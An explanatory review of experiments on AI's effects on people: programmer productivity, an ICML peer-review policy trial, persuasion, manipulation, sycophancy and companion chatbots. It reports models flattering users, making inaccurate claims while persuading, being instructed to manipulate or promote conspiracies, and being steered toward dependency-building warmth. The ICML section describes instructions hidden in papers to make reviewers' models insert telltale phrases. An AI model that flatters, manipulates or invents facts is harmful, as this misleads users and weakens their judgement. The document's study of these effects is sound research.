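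The benefit can also shrink between early work and the finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) summarises research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, in which programmers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%. They started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases than programmers without AI. More new software reached the app stores, with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to the steps that people still do themselves, which AI had not sped up. These are all reasonable measures of output, but the apparent benefit of AI ranges from very large to none depending on which one a researcher chooses.

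AI therefore probably now speeds up experienced programmers, despite the slowdown measured in early 2025. METR thought in February 2026 that programmers were gaining more from AI than a year earlier, and the models have improved considerably since. Its newer comparison of two models provides evidence of a large gain on one kind of task. But none of these studies reliably measures how much a current agent speeds up an expert's ordinary work compared with no AI, and this is becoming harder to measure because people are increasingly reluctant to work without AI.

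### Assigning a policy is different from assigning use

Employers and conferences, however, often want to know what will happen if they allow AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested this from January to April 2026 in its own peer review, in which researchers read submitted papers, score them and recommend whether to accept them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment.

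The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organisers randomised the reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, placing 1,008 under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive one. Reviewers chose their own models, so the result is not specific to any one model.

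Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, to keep differences between papers out of the comparison. The scores were almost identical, with a difference of 0.002 points on a six-point scale (interval from −0.067 to 0.071). Reviewers' confidence did not differ. Reviews under the permissive policy were 199 characters longer on average.

A separate randomisation switched 1,686 papers to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

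The results do not rule out an effect of language model use on reviews, because many reviewers did not follow the policies. In an anonymous survey in July, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, and 8.5% of those under the permissive policy said they had not used one. More than a third of the permissive group reported at least one prohibited use, such as drafting part of a review. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers that would make a language model insert telltale phrases into its output. This caught 398 reviewers who had broken the ban and had also submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 of their papers. The method could detect only reviewers who uploaded the whole file and kept the phrases.

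According to the survey, the policies changed the share of reviewers using language models by at most about 69 percentage points, from 22.5% to 91.5%. Dividing the policy's effect by this difference, as with contamination in an ordinary trial, gives a rough estimate of the effect of using a language model. This widens the interval for paper scores to about a tenth of a point in either direction, which is still small.

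A different measure of use gives a much less certain answer. Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written or not, judged 48.2% of reviews in the randomised conservative group to be human-written, compared with 35.4% in the permissive group. If the relevant kind of use is letting a model write some of the text, the policies changed it by only about 13 percentage points. Dividing the effect on scores by that difference widens the interval to about half a point either way, which could decide whether a conference accepts a paper. Both calculations assume that the policies affected scores only through the kind of use being measured. Both measures are also imperfect, because the survey covered many reviewers who had asked for the policy they got, and Pangram can mistake polished human writing for a model's.

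The experiment is good evidence that a conference choosing between these two policies, and enforcing them about as well as ICML did, can expect the choice to make little difference to scores or decisions. It doesn't show what would happen if everyone obeyed the policies, or if reviewers were free to ask a model whether a paper is any good.

The reviewers' own impressions were much more favourable than the measurements. Of those who used a language model, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews and 76.3% said it had saved time. Yet the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, rated the reviews from the two randomised groups almost equally. In the comparison between papers, ratings were 0.08 higher under the permissive policy, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for review length halved that difference. Users may have improved their reviews in ways that area chairs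 don't notice, and noncompliance would hide part of any real gain. But if three quarters of users had written much better reviews, some of the improvement should have shown up in the ratings. The experiment did not measure time, so the reported savings are unverified, as those of METR's programmers were until they were compared with measured times.

### What people can do without AI

None of these experiments measured what people could do once they no longer had AI. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI assistance reduced people's opportunities to develop expertise in some settings and supported learning in others. To tell which has happened, researchers need to test people without AI.

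Suppose 200 pupils practise algebra for a month, half of them with a chatbot. The chatbot group gets 90% of the practice problems right, and the other group gets 60%. A week later, everyone takes the same test without AI, and the chatbot group averages 55% while the other group averages 62%. The test measures what the pupils learned, but the practice scores also reflect the chatbot's help, so a school that saw only the practice scores could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had improved learning.

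Pupils who practise algebra with a chatbot may believe they have learned it, since they have just spent a month getting nearly everything right. Researchers can measure this by asking them to predict their test scores beforehand. If the chatbot group predicts 80% and gets 55%, the chatbot has harmed their judgement of their own ability as well as their algebra. They may then see no reason to study more.

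The result of a study of one chatbot applies to that chatbot, used in that way. A chatbot that gives answers on request lets pupils skip the work that practice is meant to make them do, while one that offers only hints leaves most of that work to them. To test whether this difference affects learning, researchers can randomly assign pupils to a plain chatbot, a restricted one or none. Comparing the two chatbots shows the effect of the restrictions, and comparing the restricted chatbot with none shows whether pupils learn anything from it that they wouldn't learn from ordinary practice. Looking at how pupils chose to use the plain chatbot can't replace the restricted group, because keen pupils may ask for more explanations and would have done better anyway.

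Researchers also have to decide whether to hold the number of practice problems or the practice time constant. If both groups do the same 50 problems, the chatbot group may finish in half the time, and a lower test score might reflect less study. If both practise for the same number of hours, the chatbot group will see more problems. A set number of problems suits studies of homework, where pupils stop when they finish, and a set time suits studies of timed lessons.

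The timing of the test also matters. Pupils may do well on a test straight after practice but forget the material by the following week, so a claim of lasting benefit needs a later test. Pupils who have just lost a familiar tool may do badly for a while because they have to change how they work, even if they know as much as anyone else. Testing them again after a few weeks without AI would help to separate this disruption from a lasting loss of skill.

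Studies of work rarely include such a test, and some designs can't detect a change in skill at all. METR's trials with programmers randomised jobs rather than people, so each programmer kept switching between working with AI and without it. If months of using AI had made the programmers worse at working alone, their jobs without AI would have taken longer, which would have made AI look more helpful. One participant in the later trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which could have meant lost skill or just lost patience. To distinguish between the two, researchers would have to assign some programmers to use AI and others to work without it for months, then have everyone do the same jobs unaided. Recruiting the group without AI would be difficult, because many people now refuse to do even half their work without it.

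Peer review has the same gap. More than a third of respondents to the ICML survey were doctoral students, who learn to judge research partly by reviewing it. Organisers could test whether language models affect this learning by later asking both groups to review, without AI, a paper containing a deliberate error. The error would need to be fairly easy to spot. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

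## Effects on beliefs and judgement

To study how AI affects people's views on politics or on quarrels between friends, researchers measure how far those views move after a conversation with a chatbot and compare this with the change in people who had a different conversation. They measure change rather than accuracy because most of these questions, unlike those on an algebra test, have no right answer.

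### Measuring a change of mind

In the standard persuasion experiment, participants first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control condition, often a chat about something unrelated. Everyone rates the statement again immediately afterwards and, in some studies, weeks or months later.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuaded group ends at 62 while the control group ends at 52. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group moved 2 points without hearing any argument. Random assignment would make this comparison fair even without the first rating, but people's final opinions depend heavily on where they started, so adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise. The first rating also shows who was opposed to begin with.

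An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a fifth of participants moved 50 points and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 10% of people changed their minds. Researchers can instead count the people who switched sides, as Akbulut and colleagues did in their study of manipulation. This count is closer to what matters in a vote, but it treats a move from 49 to 51 as a changed belief and ignores a move from 10 to 45.

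### Conspiracy theories

Much of the recent interest in AI persuasion began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a study of 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence point by point. Belief fell by an average of about 20% of its starting level, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64. The effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and the other 0.8% as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a briefing on the study.

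People may have changed their minds because the facts persuaded them or because they thought of a machine as impartial. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a follow-up experiment with 955 people, supports the first explanation, since conspiracy belief also fell when participants thought they were talking to a human.

The same method can also promote conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people are not inherently harder to mislead than to inform. Debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, though, and later corrections reversed the harmful effects. Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These protections depend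 on whoever runs the model, and someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory is unlikely to tell it to be accurate.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

On most political questions, both sides have some true things to say. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest test of how models argue about them. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions, and compared the effects:

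| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message it had written | 2.9 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

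The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from OpenAI's further training of the newer one. Personalisation, which many people had feared most, made little difference. However, the models had only a participant's initial opinion, the reasons for it and a few facts such as age and party. An assistant that has read someone's messages for a year would have much more information about them.

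The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But only 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise.

That doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to make facts up, and it was no more persuasive, though the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, perhaps because a model pushed to give more facts starts to make them up.

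People may not notice when their conversation partner makes false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

That study, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, also compared models with skilled people. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, picked the issues they thought they could argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political, and the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then limited the models to messages about as short and slow as the debaters'. The number of claims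 per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. This supports the idea that AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims, but the restriction changed length, speed and content together, so it can't isolate the effect of the claims.

Earlier research mostly found a smaller gap or none. *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to pool eight studies and found that messages from language models were more persuasive than the comparison messages by 0.143 standard deviations. A 2025 expert review had estimated the difference at 0.020. Results varied widely across the pooled studies, and the AI agents had included one study that did not measure persuasion, so neither average is a good guide to how persuasive a current model is in conversation.

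### From opinions to actions

People can agree with a petition and never sign it. Their stated opinions are also easy to change temporarily, particularly if they guess what the researchers are hoping for. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore had models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 ask people to sign real petitions. Participants who agreed had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who finished signing.

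Talking to the model raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, or about 13 and 20 more signers per 100 participants. Unlike points on an opinion scale, these percentage points measure how many more people signed.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. The researchers attribute this to the two outcomes involving different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

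The correlations are imprecise because one experiment had only 15 conditions and the other only eight. All eight strategies also raised signatures by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation to predict. Opinions and actions may therefore be more closely related than these figures suggest. Even so, a developer can't assume that the model that changes opinions most will also change behaviour most.

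In the comparison of AI with skilled persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured effects on donations. They gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence per person relative to the control group. Professional canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised them by about 7 pence. A pound is a small amount, and people might be harder to persuade if they were spending their own savings.

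### Telling manipulation from persuasion

None of these results shows whether the influence was legitimate. Akbulut and colleagues judge legitimacy by how the influence works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to reject the conclusion. Manipulation bypasses their reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. A chatbot that compares the past returns of two investment funds is using rational persuasion, but one that invents a deadline to stop the user thinking the choice over is manipulating them, even if the fund turns out to be a good one.

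By this account, manipulation does two kinds of harm. It disrespects the person whether or not it succeeds, and if it succeeds it may also lead to a bad decision. The researchers measured these separately. For the first, a language model checked every reply in the public policy conversations for eight techniques, such as appeals to guilt, pressure to conform and false urgency. For the second, they recorded changes in participants' beliefs and asked them to act, for example by giving up part of their bonus to support a campaign group or to buy a trial of a food supplement. The groups and supplements were fictional, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

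As described earlier, telling the model to manipulate people on policy questions made these techniques far more common but produced no significant difference in outcomes. This may be because people recognise a guilt trip and resent it. Both versions of the model also argued the same case, so participants heard many of the same ordinary arguments either way, and facts may have accounted for most of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that telling a model to use certain psychological strategies, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, made it less persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive.

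A total count can also combine techniques that have opposite correlations with belief change. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less movement towards the model's position, but people were more likely to move towards that position when the model maligned a group. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. A firmer test would randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot that each used one technique but made the same factual claims.

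The measure is also narrower than the definition, which includes misrepresenting information. False statistics are not among the eight techniques, so a chatbot that calmly recited invented figures could score zero. A full measure of manipulation would need to include fact-checking, because the persuasive models made many inaccurate claims and people rarely seemed to notice.

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on participants to test whether a model falls under the ban, so they have to infer the likelihood of such harm from experiments with small stakes, such as a lost bonus.

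### Influence that nobody intended

A model can change people's decisions without being instructed to persuade them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries written by language models. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%, although the university describes it as "32% more likely".

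Neither figure estimates the effect of a typical AI summary, because the researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive. In their wider tests, summaries changed the sentiment of a review in 26.5% of cases. If all of those changes were as drastic as the chosen examples and made the product sound better, and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be about 8 points. The real average is probably lower, because many changes will have been milder. The models were also small or old (the only closed model was GPT-3.5-turbo), so newer ones may summarise more faithfully.

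However, the experiment shows how an error in a summary can become an error in a decision. Somebody who reads only the summary can't know what it left out, so a shop that asked customers whether its summaries were clear and helpful would not find the problem.

In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured people's beliefs and attitudes before and after they used ChatGPT to evaluate information about flu vaccination and climate change. This before-and-after comparison alone can't show that ChatGPT caused a change, since thinking about vaccines for ten minutes might have the same effect. A change also isn't necessarily harmful, since it may correct a false belief. To judge unintended influence, researchers need to measure both how much beliefs changed and whether they became more accurate.

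### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is another kind of unintended influence, one that mostly strengthens what the user already believes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how common sycophancy is. It tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

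The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove of what the participant had done.

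People who talked to the approving version about their own conflicts rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a 1-to-7 scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The effects were larger for imagined disputes, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels and have already formed a view. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

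These numbers are harder to interpret than they look because the experiments compared a flattering model with a disapproving one, which few people would want as an adviser either. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the disapproving model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from that model talking people into apologies. The researchers did not include a neutral model, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

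It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts. The imagined disputes at least had a verdict from the forum, but nobody heard the other side of the participants' own stories, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The results show convincingly that a model's stance affects how people judge their own behaviour, but not how often the approving model made that judgement worse.

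### Why satisfaction ratings miss the harm

Participants rated the sycophantic replies roughly 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones and trusted the sycophantic model more. In the live conversations, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. A company that chose between the two versions based on user preference would pick the one that left users less willing to apologise. If it then trained its next model on those ratings, the model would probably become more sycophantic.

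Users can't easily correct for this because they don't recognize the flattery. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants described the approving and disapproving models as objective about equally often. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a human. People trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but they were swayed just as much.

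Ratings also leave out the other person in the quarrel, such as a friend who never gets an apology. And users give their ratings at the end of the chat, before they can find out whether the advice was good.

People may prefer sycophancy less strongly than these figures imply, because the alternative was a model that scolded them. A tactful model that took users' feelings seriously and also asked how the other person saw things might get equally high ratings. This is worth testing because, if it did, companies would have no commercial reason to keep the flattery.

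### From a paid session to ordinary life

Persuasion experiments pay people for their attention. In the comparison with expert persuaders, participants spent a median of 14 minutes on a political conversation, which few people would spend on a campaign message. If a chatbot moves everyone who uses it by 10 points, but only 2% of voters use it, average opinion in the electorate will move by 0.2 points. If the other side has a chatbot too, some of that shift will cancel out.

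People who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot will probably support the campaign already. That would limit the chatbot's effect on opinions, but not necessarily on behaviour, because the extra petition signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 the researchers who had tested the debaters contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, and about 69% of those who had discussed political issues responded. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to be mere politeness towards the researchers. Fading matters less when the conversation takes place in the final week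 before an election, because the effect needs to last only a few days.

Participants usually don't know what the researchers have told the model to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively, and found that it offered some protection. In earlier research, merely labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, so giving people a reason for suspicion seems to help more than telling them a message came from AI. People who already know that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may be selective may therefore be harder to influence than participants who have had no warning.

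Researchers can't easily observe persuasion where it normally happens unless they experiment on people without their knowledge, as one team did on Reddit. They can come closer to normal conditions by having participants talk to a chatbot several times, or by giving them access to one and seeing who uses it.

Laboratory studies of personal advice may instead understate exposure, since people ask chatbots about their relationships without being paid to. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had sought relationship advice from AI. Participants in their experiment had one conversation about one fairly minor conflict and answered the questions straight afterwards. The experiment therefore could not show what weeks of such agreement would do, or how many of the people who said they were willing to apologise did so.

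## Effects on loneliness, dependence and social life

Loneliness and dependence usually develop over weeks or months, so researchers study them with longitudinal designs, in which the same people answer the same questions several times. People's opinions of a chatbot can also change over that time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots that tried to befriend the user with chatbots that kept their distance. After one conversation, people rated the friendly ones 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, four weeks later, the difference was 4 points. Testing only first conversations would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness.

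### Setting the amount of use

Researchers have to decide how much participants should use the chatbot and then get them to do it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) required participants to spend at least ten minutes a day on their assigned activity for 21 days. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and a researcher checked them. Participants also earned a bonus for taking part on at least five days a week. On average, they took part on 6.6 days a week.

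Such a design can show the effect of ten minutes of use a day, but not of three hours. People may also respond differently to a chatbot they open for a $10 bonus than to one they open because they can't sleep. The five-week *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* took a looser approach. It encouraged 89 people to talk about their feelings and social lives with whichever of four commercial chatbots they chose, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. According to Guingrich and Graziano, the encouraged group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. Because the comparison group could use AI too, the study estimates the effect of extra use.

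None of the trials described here randomly assigned people to different amounts of use, such as five minutes, half an hour and an hour, which researchers would need to do to find out how the amount matters. Kirk and colleagues came closest, by also recruiting 1,506 people who had one conversation and returned a month later, but they did not assign people to the studies at random.

Participants also drop out of long studies. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 28 of the 183 participants dropped out, about 12 from the chatbot group and 16 from the control group, and the analysis covers only the 155 who finished. Anyone the chatbot had made miserable might well have left and would then be missing from the results. The similar dropout numbers are reassuring, though people in the two groups may have left for different reasons.

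### Heavy users who are lonelier

A four-week trial by Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, described effects of both the mode and the type of conversation. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect of either on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer did worse on these outcomes, whichever mode and conversation type they were assigned.

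When the first version of the paper on the trial came out, alongside OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT records, Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". The trial can't establish this, because participants were randomly assigned a voice but chose how long to talk to it. The finding about heavy users is therefore observational.

Comparing the loneliness of heavy and light users only at the end of a study could be misleading. Suppose some lonely people start at 3.0 on a four-point loneliness scale and talk to a chatbot for half an hour a day, which brings them down to 2.8. Some sociable people start at 1.5, talk to it for five minutes a day and stay at 1.5. The heavy users end the study far lonelier than the light users, even though the chatbot helped them. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would fix this, but it wouldn't account for events during the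 study. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also have more empty evenings to fill with a chatbot.

Knowing whether chatbot use or loneliness increased first helps a little in working out which causes the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Loneliness may therefore lead people to chatbots, and chatbots may make some of them lonelier, but the evidence for the second claim depends on the measure. The researchers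 call their analyses exploratory. A partner moving out could also explain why loneliness increases after chatbot use does, if people turn to a chatbot straight away and feel loneliest some months later, when friends have stopped checking on them.

### A companion app or word games

Guingrich and Graziano avoided this problem by randomly assigning half their participants to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, and half to play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Both groups typed alone on a device for about the same time, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of conversing with a chatbot.

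After three weeks, Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with one's social life. The groups also didn't differ in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire for connection on days 7 and 14 (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7), but this difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this desire as a wish to connect with other people, which would be a good sign. However, participants were asked whether they needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so a high score could also mean that the chatbot left people wanting something it couldn't give them.

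The chatbot was not especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the people who had played word games. But unlike most people who become attached to Replika, these participants had not gone looking for a companion.

The paper also suggests why some people are affected more than others. Participants who wanted company saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported bigger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. These links are only correlations, because the researchers randomised neither the wish for company nor how humanlike the chatbot seemed. The correlation between seeming humanlike and reported effects was 0.52. It was 0.33 among people who had been playing Wordle, which suggests that some people simply give more extreme answers.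 People who found the chatbot more humanlike also showed no greater change on the social health scale.

### Chatbots that try to make friends

Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a chatbot and varied its relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that goes with this behaviour. Adding the pattern while the model writes makes it warmer, and subtracting it makes it colder, a technique called steering. Researchers can multiply the pattern by any number to set the strength of the effect. They used five strengths from −1, which was cold and formal, to +1, which was the most relationship-seeking. At 0 the model behaved as usual.

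The 2,028 British participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

The warm versions increased every questionnaire measure of attachment compared with the cold ones. Separation distress, measured as sadness when conversations ended, was 6 points higher out of 100. Feeling understood was 10 points higher, and the wish for AI companionship in future was about 6 points higher. Attachment peaked at a warmth level of +0.5 and was lower at +1, perhaps because people found the extreme version creepy or insincere. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, closer to the peak than to either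 extreme.

To measure attachment without a questionnaire, the researchers also let people choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. People with the moderately warm version did so most often, but goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest version, and the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. Some of these people were probably just being polite. However, the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as in the group that had only one conversation, which suggests that politeness was not the only reason, although people were not randomly assigned to these two groups.

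Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something and wanting it, since people can go on wanting a thing they enjoy less and less. Over the month, 23.0% of participants became sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. However, sadness rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so 28% would show both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. The randomised comparison is better evidence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions produced this pattern in one more person per 23 users than the cold versions did. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so the increase may partly have been a response to the end of the study.

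The warm and cold versions had no measurably different effect on well-being. They differed by 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically vary) in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the political group did better and the personal group did about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal group missed a benefit more than that it was harmed, but this comparison was not randomised either.

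### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of a chatbot that keeps taking the user's side, in five experiments with 3,075 Americans between January and April 2026. The researchers used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and instructed a sycophantic chatbot to affirm the user's views. A neutral chatbot gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter, they added a second step to remove any validating phrases from the neutral chatbot's replies. The neutral chatbot is a fairer comparison than the disapproving one in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

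In their first experiment, 228 people said what support they wanted for a personal problem. They valued understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. When 391 other people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots, they rated the sycophantic version no higher than the neutral one for information, but higher for understanding and reassurance, the kinds of support the first group had preferred from people close to them.

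In the next experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. After using the sycophantic version, they expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

For the longitudinal trial, the researchers recruited 1,400 adults who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each to the sycophantic chatbot, the neutral one, a challenging one that questioned the user's reasoning, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each of at least seven turns. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. Participants chose from 16 topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as dropping a friend or neglecting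 sleep. Agreement is most likely to do harm in such cases, so the effects may be smaller across everything people ask chatbots about.

Attrition was 15.7% in the chatbot groups and 10% in the group without a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in attrition across conditions, but their test statistic fits a comparison of three groups, presumably the three chatbots. If the four groups were roughly equal in size, the difference between 15.7% and 10% is larger than chance would usually produce. Completing 12 conversations is much more work than completing two surveys, which may explain the difference. The higher attrition makes comparisons with the group without a chatbot less reliable, but doesn't affect comparisons between the chatbots. The analysis covered 1,364 people and included the answers dropouts gave before leaving. This avoids bias only if those answers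 account for the reasons people left.

Only one of the trial's four main outcomes differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral versions. Users of both versions still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic version. The other three outcomes were how understood users felt by other people, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

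The finding about social life comes from a secondary measure that the researchers had preregistered as exploratory. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. If one person were picked at random from each group, the user of the sycophantic version would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in emotional well-being, although users of the sycophantic version felt better right after their conversations.

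It is also unclear which version caused the difference. Satisfaction was measured weekly, but the group without a chatbot completed only the surveys at the beginning and end, so it can't be used for comparison. Flattery may have made people less satisfied with their friends, or three weeks of balanced advice may have improved their friendships a little.

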